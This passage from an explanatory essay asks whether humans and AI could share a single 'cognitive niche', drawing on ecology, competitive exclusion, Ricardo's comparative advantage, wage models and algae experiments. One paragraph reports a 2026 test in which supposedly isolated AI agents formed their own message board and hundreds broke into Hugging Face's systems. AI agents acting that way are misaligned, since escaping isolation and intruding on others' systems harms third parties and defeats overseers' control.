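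Kelly gave two reasons to expect AI to end up elsewhere in that space. The first is that designs involve trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. The second is that the material a mind runs on affects how it thinks. In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given unlimited time and memory. In practice, silicon chips and brains are fast at different things, so Kelly expected thinking on silicon to be unlike ours. He called the likely result "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

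*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), makes a similar case. Its four authors, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argue that people seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a programmer can easily write software that beats him. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people. Walking is easy for people because evolution made them good at what their ancestors needed to survive.

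Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

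Both sides can be right because they use different standards of generality. Most possible problems don't affect anyone's survival, so the single-niche argument needs only the weaker kind, in which a lineage can learn to get whatever its competitor lives on.

Differences between minds create separate niches only if they also affect what those minds live on. A squirrel's memory is part of its niche because it leads the squirrel to buried acorns. Carlsen's weakness against chess computers has no such effect, because he and the computer do not depend on the same food. Most people today use their skills at work to pay for food and housing, so the question is whether they would still have skills that a person or a machine will pay for.

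Kelly's own comparison with machinery suggests a problem with his argument. He observed that no single machine can beat an average person at everything, although machines as a class can beat any person at running, lifting and precise cutting. Whether people are excluded depends on what the whole class can do. If a worker loses one job to a crane and the next to a sewing machine, it doesn't help that the crane can't sew. If AI developers build thousands of specialists, or one system that passes each task to the right specialist, the trade-offs within each specialist protect people very little.

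Goldfeder and colleagues illustrate their view with two partly overlapping regions, one for the tasks humans can do and one for the tasks AI can do. But they propose as a goal an AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. If anyone built it, the human region would lie entirely inside the AI region, and people would have a separate niche only if they were still the better competitors at some of those tasks.

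*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, described Kelly's arguments as unconvincing. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, AI could surpass people on each of them. Kelly also said there was no evidence that AI was improving exponentially. That was defensible in 2017 but is now out of date, since the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially.

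### Where AI still trails people

Current evidence does show that AI's abilities are uneven. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) think current AI models match or exceed people in many kinds of task but remain fairly poor at working together. They cite 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, often because agents lost information when passing work to one another. On planning tasks with many successive steps, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70%.

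Imas and colleagues also cite a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents set up their own message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They count this as a breakdown because the agents were acting on false shared beliefs instead of doing their assigned tasks. But it is weak evidence that AI systems can't coordinate, since hundreds of them coordinated without anyone's help.

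*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a 2025 note on economic growth, argues that people could also keep some essential physical jobs for a long time if moving and handling objects takes enough computing power. People would keep those jobs indefinitely only if machines could never do them or if the total supply of computing power stopped growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people also have an advantage in checking AI's work and deciding what it should aim for, because they have learned from living in the physical world. The paper calls this advantage "strictly provisional", since AI systems that can simulate the world may acquire much of the same knowledge.

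Lists of such gaps go out of date quickly. Several gaps cited in 2025, including research-level mathematics problems, closed within about a year. The figures on failing teams of agents also date from 2025, although an OpenAI researcher whom Imas and colleagues cite said in September 2026 that it was still difficult to get agents to divide up work productively. A niche that depends on what AI cannot yet do may therefore be real but temporary.

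A more durable reason for people to remain useful, according to Imas and colleagues, is that people differ from one another, while copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which a low score pulls down sharply. Each person alone has a competence of 1.8, but together they average 5 on each skill, which gives them a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both beats either person working alone, but any number of copies of it still score 3, so the pair beats them. The pair's advantage disappears once the AI scores more than 5 at both, or once developers train separate AI coders and writers.

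### Comparative advantage

People could lose every one of these advantages and still have work, according to a principle that economists have used for two centuries to explain trade. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo imagined that England and Portugal both make cloth and wine, but Portugal makes both with less labour.

| Workers needed for a year | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine |
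|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Suppose England has 220 workers and Portugal has 170, so each country can make one unit of cloth and one of wine. If England makes only cloth and Portugal makes only wine, they produce 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine. If England then trades one unit of cloth for one of wine, it ends up with 1.2 units of cloth and 1 of wine, while Portugal has 1 of cloth and 1.125 of wine. Both have more than before, even though England is worse at making both goods. England has a comparative advantage in cloth because its disadvantage there is smaller.

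If Portugal stands for AI and England for humans, the two would divide work much as species with different niches divide a habitat. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith makes this case for a world in which AI is better at every job. Suppose some computing power can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, and a human doctor can produce $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as a doctor would give up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to give the appointment to the human. Smith argues that this holds however much computing power there is, as long as people always have a more valuable use for it.

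Trade gives each side a reason to leave some work to the other, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows what happens when one side becomes very large. In Ricardo's example, a huge Portugal would need more cloth than England could make, so it would make both goods itself and set their prices. A unit of cloth would then sell for the yearly pay of the 90 Portuguese workers who could make it. England needs 100 workers to make the same cloth, so each could earn at most 90% of a Portuguese worker's pay.

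If the Portuguese workers are copies of an AI system, human pay depends on what a copy costs to hire. The English worker earns $90 a day if a copy costs $100 a day, but only 90 cents if it costs $1. In Restrepo's model, average wages are higher than before AI, and wages stay above zero because a person's work frees computing power for other uses. But a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

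Restrepo's optimism about wages depends partly on the simplifying assumption that the economy produces everything from computing power and labour, so it cannot run out of land. Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) adds land to a standard formula for output, *Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, including AI, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output and leaves wages unchanged.

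Land, however, stays fixed. If labour and capital both double, the formula multiplies wages by 2⁻ᶜ. When *c* is 0.1, wages fall by about 7% with each doubling and by half after ten doublings, unless technology improves enough to make up the difference. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he expects innovation to approach physical limits eventually.

In an economy with only human workers, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because people would die and labour would become scarce again. AI workers remove this floor because they can replace the missing workers and do not need food. Barnett's own guess is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He stresses that people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

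Barnett and Noah Smith disagree less than it first appears. Smith's doctor keeps her job because AI faces a limit that people don't, such as the difficulty of building chip factories. He agrees that if AI's owners could turn energy into more AI without such a limit, they might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food. He gives the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. After cars arrived, people had better uses for the city land and human labour that horses required, and the number of horses collapsed. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same comparison and concludes that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

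A model by Imas and colleagues shows how people could keep their jobs while their pay falls, then lose them suddenly. It has twelve human specialists and two human coordinators, and running one AI copy costs 1 unit. Without AI, each specialist earns 4.15. When AI matches the average person, the specialists all keep their jobs, but their pay falls to 2.90. When AI surpasses everyone at both tasks, specialists survive in a small "niche market" and earn 0.39, which they accept because they would have only 0.25 without work. In another version, people will not work for less than 1. As AI gets better at coordinating in that version, all-AI firms suddenly become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. The paper presents these as scenarios, not forecasts.

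Ricardo noted that his result holds only because capital and workers do not move easily between countries, a condition that AI may not meet. If they did, he wrote, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off with both goods made in Portugal. He thought most investors would rather keep their money at home than trust it to a foreign government. But an investor can move money from a company that employs people to one that runs AI without sending it abroad.

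Trade theory also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. A farmer with a secure title to her land could grow rich by leasing it to a data-centre company, while her tenants might lose their homes and livelihoods. If the company could take the land without paying, she would gain nothing. Trading partners do not always respect each other's property. Ricardo used trade between England and Portugal as his example, and Matthew Watson (2015) argues that England had used gunboat diplomacy and economic power to shape that trade in its own favour. He also argues that the history behind Ricardo's numbers includes the forced appropriation of Brazilian gold that enslaved people had mined.

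## The case that "the cognitive niche" is a metaphor

People who regard "the cognitive niche" as a metaphor argue that the term refers to a set of abilities, or a way of life built on them, rather than scarce resources. If they are right, two lineages can both be intelligent without either having to displace the other.

### Winterhalder on niche and culture

The anthropologist Bruce Winterhalder made an early version of this objection against Wolpoff's single-species hypothesis. In *Hominid paleoecology* (1980), he argued that the exclusion principle rests on too many assumptions to settle whether early human relatives coexisted. He added that ecologists had developed it for nearly the opposite purpose, to explain how so many species live together.

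Ecologists who use the principle in this way start from the fact that several species coexist, infer that they must differ, and look for the difference. In the 1950s Robert MacArthur did this with five species of warbler that eat insects in the same spruce forests of the north-eastern United States, and found that they feed mostly in different parts of the trees. Wolpoff reasoned in the other direction. He assumed that species did not differ and inferred that one would go extinct. According to *Hominid paleoecology*, nearly every change that makes the principle more realistic also reveals something that helps competitors coexist.

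In his 1981 paper, Winterhalder wrote that equating niche with culture "has no analytic meaning". Suppose one species digs up roots with pointed sticks and another cuts meat from carcasses with stone flakes. Both have culture, so the equation gives them the same niche, even though their diets don't overlap. To work out whether they could coexist, an ecologist would have to know what each one eats, where and when. It wouldn't help to know that both have culture or general intelligence.

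Winterhalder also used foraging theory to predict how an early human relative would react to a new competitor. According to that theory's compression hypothesis, a forager facing competition at first searches fewer places but keeps eating the same foods. Suppose a forager averages 10 kilocalories a minute, including search time. A root that yields 13 kilocalories per minute of digging is worth eating. If a rival thins out the food and the average drops to 7, the root is still worth eating, but a thicket that the rival has stripped to 4 kilocalories a minute is no longer worth visiting. Winterhalder therefore expected the two species to separate first by place, and perhaps by time of day. Over many generations they would evolve further apart, probably in diet as well.

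But Wolpoff's argument depends only partly on equating niche with culture. He also claimed that a species with culture can learn to use whatever its competitor uses, which would increase the overlap between the two species while competition reduced it. This claim is about food and territory, and it may hold for only some pairs of species. Winterhalder allowed that human relatives were unusual, writing that generalists are normally the weaker competitors but that these generalists seem to have competed successfully.

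### An ability is not a niche

Species can share an ability without sharing a niche, as flight shows. Insects were flying more than 300 million years ago, birds began about 150 million years ago, and bats began more than 50 million years ago. Birds and bats both began flying when there were already many other flyers, and all three groups still fly. No lineage occupies flight as a niche, because flight isn't a resource that flyers use up. Swallows hunt insects by day and most bats hunt them by night, while hummingbirds drink nectar and vultures eat carrion.

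Two flying species compete when they need the same insects or the same nesting holes. Animals that cannot fly can also compete with them, as when a squirrel takes over a woodpecker's hole. Sharing an ability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two species to compete.

A better term for something as broad as flight may be "adaptive zone", which the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson introduced in 1944. An adaptive zone is a general way of life that can contain many niches. One of Simpson's main examples was how some horses moved from browsing on leaves to grazing on grass. Several species of grazing horse then lived in North America at the same time. If general intelligence is an adaptive zone, the arrival of a second lineage is not by itself a reason to expect the first to disappear.

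It doesn't guarantee safety either. The multituberculates were small mammals, many of them rodent-like, that had existed since the Jurassic. They dwindled and died out after rodents spread, and some palaeontologists attribute this to competition with them. Whether a zone has room for a newcomer depends on what the newcomer eats and where it lives.

Human groups are a closer comparison, since they have the same intelligence but live in very different ways. In the 1950s the anthropologist Fredrik Barth used the idea of niches to describe three peoples of Swat, in northern Pakistan. The Pathans farmed the lower valleys, where the land gives two crops a year. The Kohistanis lived higher up, where they grew one crop and moved their herds with the seasons. The Gujars were mainly herders and used land that the other two left unused. But the Kohistanis had once lived in the lower valleys too, until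 the Pathans drove them out. So equally intelligent groups coexisted in the region as a whole, but one still excluded another from the best land.

Another weakness of the comparison with flight is that flying doesn't help an animal acquire the other abilities that flyers have. A swallow cannot learn to find insects by echo, as a bat does, or grow a beak for drinking nectar. General intelligence does help its owner acquire new abilities, including those that a competitor depends on. The example of flight therefore shows only that two lineages needn't share a niche just because both are intelligent. They might still come to need the same things through learning.

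### Whether a niche can be vacant

The biologist Richard Lewontin rejected the idea that a niche can exist before anything occupies it, an idea found in Grinnell and in Bostrom's remark about humans getting there first. *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche* (Justus 2019) quotes a 1985 passage by Lewontin and the ecologist Richard Levins, who argued that there are infinitely many conceivable niches because one can divide up the world in infinitely many ways. Unless one way of dividing it is correct, they wrote, a niche with no organism in it "loses all meaning". For example, anyone can describe a niche for snakes that graze on grass, but no snake grazes. Someone who says that there is exactly one niche for general intelligence therefore needs a reason not to count two, such as one for intelligence that runs on food and another for intelligence that runs on electricity.

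Justus reaches a similar conclusion from Hutchinson's definition. Hutchinson defined a niche's boundaries by where a particular species can persist, so a niche without a species has no boundaries. By that definition, a vacant niche is a contradiction in terms, although Hutchinson sometimes wrote as if vacant niches existed.

Ecologists have nevertheless found the idea of an empty niche useful. John Lawton compared the insects that eat bracken, a common fern, in Britain and North America, and concluded that the American communities had many more empty niches and were more open to invasion. One can make much the same point without the word "niche" by saying that American bracken offers food that few insects eat. Resources can exist before anything uses them, even if niches cannot. Sunlight fell on the Sahara long before anyone made a solar panel. A newcomer can compete for such a resource whether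 or not there was already a niche for it.

Lewontin also argued that organisms partly make the environments they live in, an idea that biologists now call niche construction. Odling-Smee's *Niche construction* gives nests, burrows, webs and dams as examples. Darwin had already described the effects of earthworms' burrowing in 1881. Trappes (2021), in *Defining the Niche for Niche Construction*, explains that biologists use the term both when an animal changes its surroundings, as a beaver does by building a dam, and when it changes which surroundings affect it, as a bird does by migrating.

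*Niche construction in ecology* makes the related point that organisms determine which parts of the environment matter to them. Crude oil was of little use to most foragers, but industrial societies depend on it. Quartz matters to AI systems in a way it doesn't to any wild animal, because manufacturers use it to make the silicon for chips. If each new lineage brings new uses for things and builds new surroundings, the number of niches is not fixed in advance.

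Human history gives this some support. According to Hamilton, farming, cities and industry displaced many older ways of living but not all of them, and new ones have appeared faster than old ones have died out. A few societies still live by hunting and gathering. But the growing variety of human lives did little to help the foragers whose land was turned into fields.

Construction also uses up space and materials, and it can ruin the surroundings of others. A beaver's dam creates a pond for fish and ducks but drowns the trees that stood there. AI systems depend on data centres, power stations and cables that people have built for them. Building more of these could provide people with cheap electricity, or it could take land and water that they need. Niche construction makes it hard to say that humans and AI are competing for a single empty niche, but they could still compete for the land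 on which they build.

### Rival names for the human way of life

Researchers also disagree about what the human niche is. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept in *The cultural niche* that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People survive because they learn from others, often without understanding why a technique works. Knowledge can therefore build up over generations into something no individual could have invented.

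Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, have lived there for almost a thousand years. To do so, they needed caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They also needed lamps that burned seal fat, because there was no wood for fires, and harpoons with detachable heads for catching seals at their breathing holes.

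In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two British ships near the island. His expedition had food for three years and a large library, and his men had as much natural intelligence as the Netsilik. All of them died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

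This comparison is imperfect because Franklin's expedition had 129 men, some of whom may have had lead poisoning, while Amundsen's crew had only seven. Even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed more than a hundred people where the Netsilik lived in small groups.

A second case in the same paper avoids that problem. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, an isolated people of north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer had kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears. They remembered these things but could not make them, and their numbers fell for about 40 years. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced all three. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew. They had presumably been just as intelligent throughout, so the difference lay in what they had been able to learn.

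Whiten and Erdal (2012), in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, emphasize the group. They ask how a medium-sized ape without claws or large teeth came to compete with lions and other carnivores for big game. Their answer is a combination of cooperation, equality, language, culture and "mindreading" (the ability to work out what others think and want). In an earlier survey of 24 forager societies, they found that all but one shared food, especially meat, across the whole band. They describe such a band, typically about 30 people, as working like a single predator.

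Migliano and Vinicius (2022) make a third proposal in *The origins of human cumulative culture*. They call the human way of life the "foraging niche" and emphasise mobile camps in which many people are unrelated. In their account, the links between camps created the conditions in which the abilities behind human culture evolved.

These accounts overlap, since Pinker also includes language and cooperation in the cognitive niche. But they imply different boundaries for the niche, and so would differ on whether it includes a machine that reasons brilliantly but learns from nobody.

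| Name | Main explanation of human success | What occupies the niche | Would the solitary machine be inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive niche (Tooby and DeVore, Pinker) | Causal reasoning, with language and cooperation | Individuals who reason and share what they know | Partly |
| Cultural niche (Boyd and colleagues) | Learning from others over generations | A population with a stock of knowledge | No |
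| Socio-cognitive niche (Whiten and Erdal) | Five social and mental abilities that reinforce one another | A closely cooperating band | No |
| Foraging niche (Migliano and Vinicius) | Mobile, fairly equal groups with wide social ties | A network of camps | No |

Today's language models are far from solitary in this sense, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. They therefore fit the cultural niche better than the machine in the table does. But none of the four names identifies a resource that one occupant could take from another.

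Whiten and Erdal defend their use of "niche" by including both what a species exploits and the adaptations that let it do so. A lion's niche includes large prey as well as teeth and claws. This definition is reasonable and brings resources back in, but it also changes who the competitors are. If the human niche included hunting large animals, people's rivals were lions and hyenas, even though these animals have neither language nor javelins. A machine with both would have been a rival only if it also needed antelope or something else that people lived on.

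### Measuring the human niche

Writers on AI have seldom raised this objection. AI Impacts lists several replies to the argument that AI would be like a second species, but none concerns the meaning of "niche". The closest is that a calculator is better than every human at sums but dominates nobody, so an ability doesn't always bring the power people expect. The objection is probably rare partly because few arguments about AI risk depend on the word "niche", and partly because defenders of the single-niche view have a good reply, which begins with the fact that researchers do measure the human niche.

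Xu, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Future of the human climate niche*, found that people are concentrated in places with a mean annual temperature of about 11–15 °C. A second, smaller concentration is at about 20–25 °C, largely in the Indian monsoon region. This temperature pattern has changed little in 6,000 years, although people have spread into places with a wider range of rainfall. The finding counts against the view that intelligence has freed people from having an ordinary niche.

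Xu and colleagues think that temperature itself matters, although people might simply have stayed where their ancestors farmed. One reason they give is that about half of the world's population depends on small farms, where heat makes physical work harder. They also cite a study of 166 countries in which economic output was highest at around 13 °C. This held in rich and poor countries, and for both farm and non-farm output.

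Researchers have also measured the climates of two tool-using human lineages on the same axes. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* estimates that, before a cold period about 40,000 years ago, Neanderthals in Europe lived in places with mean annual temperatures from −1 to 12 °C and less than 1,095 mm of precipitation a year. Modern humans had a slightly narrower temperature range and almost the same precipitation range. Researchers can therefore compare the niches of two intelligent lineages without assuming that intelligence gave them the same one.

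These measurements show that a human niche is not too vague to study, but they don't show that it has room for only one lineage. Lenton, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the human cost of global warming*, estimate that climate change has already put more than 600 million people, or about 9% of the total, outside the human climate niche. Those people are still alive, so "niche" here means the conditions in which people have been concentrated, which is narrower than a niche in Hutchinson's sense. More importantly, temperature is not a limiting resource, so a data centre at 13 °C competes with a town at 13 °C only if it takes land, water or power from the town.

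Hamilton measures four dimensions of the human niche: metabolism, cognition, social life and "collective computation", meaning how groups solve problems together. His work supports both sides. He defines the cognitive niche as an ability to solve ecological problems with knowledge, as the objection claims, and he complains that researchers who write about "the human niche" rarely define or measure it. He compares the cognition of mammals by counting neurons, of which a human brain has about 86 billion, but species don't compete for neurons, so a second species with as many would not reduce the number people have.

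Energy is different because one user's consumption can leave less for another. Hamilton reports that in 2014 energy use other than food, such as fuel and electricity, averaged about 3,600 watts per person across countries, some 36 times what a human body runs on. It ranged from 200 watts in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar, and was 9,500 in the United States. In rich countries, then, most of the energy that supports a person's way of life comes in forms that machines can also use. By this measure, a household in Ohio overlaps with a data centre far more than a hunter-gatherer camp does, although the people in the household and the camp have the same kind of brain.

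### The argument without the word

In *A gentle depilation of the niche* (1981), the biologist Stuart Hurlbert proposed clearing up the confusion over "niche" by using the word only for the set of resources that an organism uses, which he divided into energy, materials and sites. By that definition general intelligence is not a niche, but the electricity, metals and land that a data centre uses are part of one. The argument about AI can then start from these resources, whether or not anyone calls them a niche.

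Justus points out that Volterra and others had derived competitive exclusion from equations that do not refer to niches. He adds that Hutchinson's definitions could not have replaced those equations, because the fundamental niche is defined without competitors and the realized niche is defined by assuming that exclusion happens.

In the version that Gause used, the growth of the first population depends on how many of each species are already present:

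growth of population 1 = *b* *N*₁ (*K* − *N*₁ − *αN*₂) / *K*

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two populations, *b* is the rate at which the first would grow if nothing held it back, and *K* is the largest number of its members that the place could support without the second. The competition coefficient *α* measures how much room one member of the second population takes up, compared with one member of the first.

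Suppose a pasture can feed 100 cows, and a sheep eats the same grass as a cow but only a fifth as much, so *α* is 0.2. If a farmer keeps 300 sheep there, they eat as much as 60 cows, and the cow herd stops growing at 40. The farmer can predict this from the amount of grass and how much each animal eats, without knowing whether cows and sheep are equally intelligent or belong to the same adaptive zone.

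The fact that people and AI systems can both reason does not determine *α* between them. It would be zero if the machines used only sunlight, minerals and land that people would never have needed, and above zero if they took farmland or made essential energy unaffordable.

The objection therefore defeats the short argument that because humans and AI would both be generally intelligent, only one of them can last. It also defeats the idea of a single position that existed before humans and that somebody must hold. But it does not show that humans and AI could coexist, and it does not affect arguments like Moravec's, which never depended on a niche. Anyone making that kind of argument has to name the resource that would run short and show that people could not do without it.

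## Is there a limiting resource that intelligence consumes?

Competitive exclusion requires a scarce resource that two populations both use up. The equation in the pasture example does not identify that resource. Its competition coefficient only measures how much each sheep holds back the cows, and the farmer could calculate this because he already knew that both ate grass. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, criticised such equations for describing competition without stating its causes, and started from the resource instead.

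Tilman counts something as a resource if a population consumes it and grows faster when more of it is available, at least up to a point. He uses "consumes" broadly, so a bird consumes a nesting hole by occupying it, because no other bird can nest there while it does. Temperature is not a resource by this definition, because populations don't consume it.

### The lowest requirement wins

Suppose a population lives on one resource, and *R* is the amount available. A common formula for its growth rate is *rR*/(*K* + *R*), where *r* is the fastest the population can grow, which it approaches when the resource is abundant. *K* is the amount of the resource at which the population grows at half its maximum rate, which is different from the *K* in the pasture equation. Members also die or drift away at a rate *m*.

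While growth exceeds losses, the population increases and eats more, so *R* falls. The population stops increasing when the two rates are equal:

*rR* / (*K* + *R*) = *m*

Solving for *R* gives the level at which this happens, which ecologists call *R*\* ("R-star"):

*R*\* = *mK* / (*r* − *m*)

*R*\* is the lowest level of a resource at which a population can maintain its numbers. If two populations live on the same resource, the one with the lower *R*\* can keep growing after the other has begun to shrink. It therefore reduces the resource to a level at which the other cannot survive.

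| | Maximum growth *r* | Half-growth level *K* | Losses *m* | *R*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast grower | 1.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Slow grower | 0.8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 |

When the resource is plentiful, the fast grower does better. At *R* = 20 it grows at 0.83 before losses, compared with 0.73 for the slow grower. The two grow equally fast at *R* = 6, and below that the slow grower is ahead. If the fast grower is alone in a lake, it brings the resource down to 1.0, where it stays. If a few slow growers then arrive, they grow at 0.27, which is more than their losses of 0.2, so they multiply and push the resource down further. When the resource reaches 0.67, the fast grower grows at only 0.14, which is too slow to replace its losses, so it is dying out.

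In Hardin's story of the bank, each depositor's interest rate was fixed, and the depositor with the higher rate won. In this model, growth rates change with the amount of resource left, and the winner depends on the rates when little is left. *Competition*, a textbook chapter, notes that the species that is fittest when the resource is unlimited can still lose. This weakens Hendrycks's comparison between humans and AI. AI systems have a high *r* because a program can be copied in moments, but *r* is only one of the three numbers that determine the winner.

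The population that can reach the larger size doesn't always win, either. Suppose a closed tank holds 10 units of nutrient, and each fast grower locks up 1 unit in its body while each slow grower locks up 2. Alone in the tank, the fast growers would reach a population of 9 and the slow growers fewer than 5. If the two were put together, the slow growers would still replace the fast growers.

Losses also matter. If *m* rises to 0.6 for both populations, their *R*\* values are equal. At 0.7, the fast grower needs a resource level of 9.3 and the slow grower needs 14, so the fast grower wins. Which of the two populations wins on the same resource can therefore depend on how dangerous the place is.

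### Tests with diatoms

Tilman and his colleagues tested this theory with diatoms, single-celled algae that build glassy shells from silicate dissolved in the water. They measured the needs of each species on its own, calculated which should outcompete the others, and then grew the species together.

*Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981) reports a test in which *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* competed for silicate, the only limiting resource, at temperatures from 8 to 24 °C. As the theory predicted, *Asterionella* won below 20 °C and *Synedra* won above it. *Asterionella*'s *K* was 2.1 micromoles of silicate per litre in cool water but rose to 10 at 24 °C, while *Synedra*'s stayed at about 5. The winner did not depend on which species started with more cells.

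At exactly 20 °C, the measured requirements of the two species did not differ significantly, but *Synedra* won from every starting mixture. It may have had a slight advantage that the measurements missed, but after-the-fact explanations like this make the exclusion principle impossible to refute, as Hardin admitted. At the other temperatures, though, the prediction came from separate measurements and could have turned out wrong.

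These results support the rule that the competitor with the lowest resource requirement wins. But at both 13 and 24 °C the winner also had the higher maximum growth rate, so they are not a clear case of a slow grower beating a fast one.

In experiments that Tilman first published in 1977, *Asterionella* competed with *Cyclotella meneghiniana* for two nutrients, phosphate and silicate. *Asterionella* can live on less phosphate and *Cyclotella* on less silicate. They also use the nutrients in different proportions, with *Asterionella* taking up about 87 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate and *Cyclotella* only about 6. The theory therefore predicts three outcomes, depending on the proportions in which the nutrients arrive. (The ratios leave out the small amounts that remain in the water when both species are present.)

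| Silicate supplied per unit of phosphate | What runs short | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than about 87 | Phosphate, for both species | *Asterionella* wins |
| Between about 6 and 87 | Silicate for *Asterionella*, phosphate for *Cyclotella* | Both survive |
| Less than about 6 | Silicate, for both species | *Cyclotella* wins |

The experiments agreed closely with these predictions. The model also explained over 70% of the variation in the two species' relative abundance along a natural gradient in Lake Michigan, although Tilman had to assume that both species died at the same rate and that nutrient levels were nearly steady.

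The middle case is stable because each species consumes relatively more of the nutrient that limits its own growth, so a species that becomes too common mainly harms itself. Tilman showed that if each species instead consumes relatively more of the nutrient that limits the other, the one with the better start wins. He called this excess consumption "hoarding". It is one way a priority effect can arise, but it requires at least two resources. With only one, as in the silicate experiments, a head start gives no lasting protection.

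Resource competition theory has a good but not perfect record in other tests. Tilman (1981), in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, tested every pairing of the four species and found that the results often matched the predictions. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list further controlled tests with bacteria, other plankton and land plants. All of these organisms have fairly fixed needs, and *R*\* would be much harder to measure for a population that can learn to live on something else.

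### How many populations can coexist

Two populations cannot both hold steady on one resource, because each holds steady only at its own *R*\*. In the example, the fast grower holds steady only when the resource is at 1.0, and the slow grower only when it is at 0.67. Wang and Liu (2019) set out the classical proof in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, and it uses the same reasoning for any number of populations. For three populations to hold steady on two resources, three curves on a graph would have to cross at a single point, which would happen only by coincidence.

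In 1970 the ecologist Simon Levin extended this reasoning from resources to "limiting factors". These include anything that affects a population's growth and changes with the size of the populations, such as a predator that becomes more common when its prey does. At a steady state, there can be no more populations than independent limiting factors. *Competitive Exclusion* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1980) traces the idea from Volterra's single resource through later versions that counted resources, "niches" and finally limiting factors.

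Levin's limit is a maximum, so two limiting factors do not guarantee that two populations will survive. If *Asterionella* had needed less of both phosphate and silicate than *Cyclotella*, it would have outcompeted *Cyclotella* at every ratio of the two. Still, the limit gives a more precise way to ask whether there is room for a second intelligent lineage, which is to count the separate factors that limit the two lineages' numbers. Sharing intelligence does not reduce that count to one.

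Armstrong and McGehee showed that the limit holds only when population sizes are constant. If populations keep rising and falling, more species than resources can coexist indefinitely. Fluctuations matter because the fast grower, which loses to the slow grower under steady scarcity, does better when the resource alternates between plentiful and absent. Suppose the resource is at 20 for 26% of the time and absent for the rest. The fast grower then averages a growth rate of 0.217, just above its losses of 0.2, while the slow grower averages 0.189 and dies out.

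Both can survive if the swings in food depend on how common each of them is. For example, whenever the slow grower became common, it might eat so much that the food crashed and then recovered in a burst, which would help the fast grower. If the swings faded once the fast grower was common, the slow grower would regain the advantage.

The best-known natural puzzle of this kind is the paradox of the plankton, which Hutchinson described in 1961. Dozens of species of drifting algae can live in the same well-mixed water, although they all need light and the same few nutrients. Hutchinson's main explanation, which Stevenson (2022) quotes in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, was "a permanent failure to achieve equilibrium". If the seasons change conditions about as quickly as one species can exclude another, no species keeps its advantage long enough to eliminate the rest.

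Stevenson tested this idea in a computer simulation where two species foraged for the same food on a grid of 2,500 cells. They needed equal amounts of food and differed only in how readily they bred. In a constant environment, the faster breeder always won, after an average of about 650 generations for one pair of species and 1,200 for another. When Stevenson added winters, the slower breeder survived them on stored food, and the faster breeder recovered quickly from low numbers. In some runs, both species then survived for more than a million generations, but this happened only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates.

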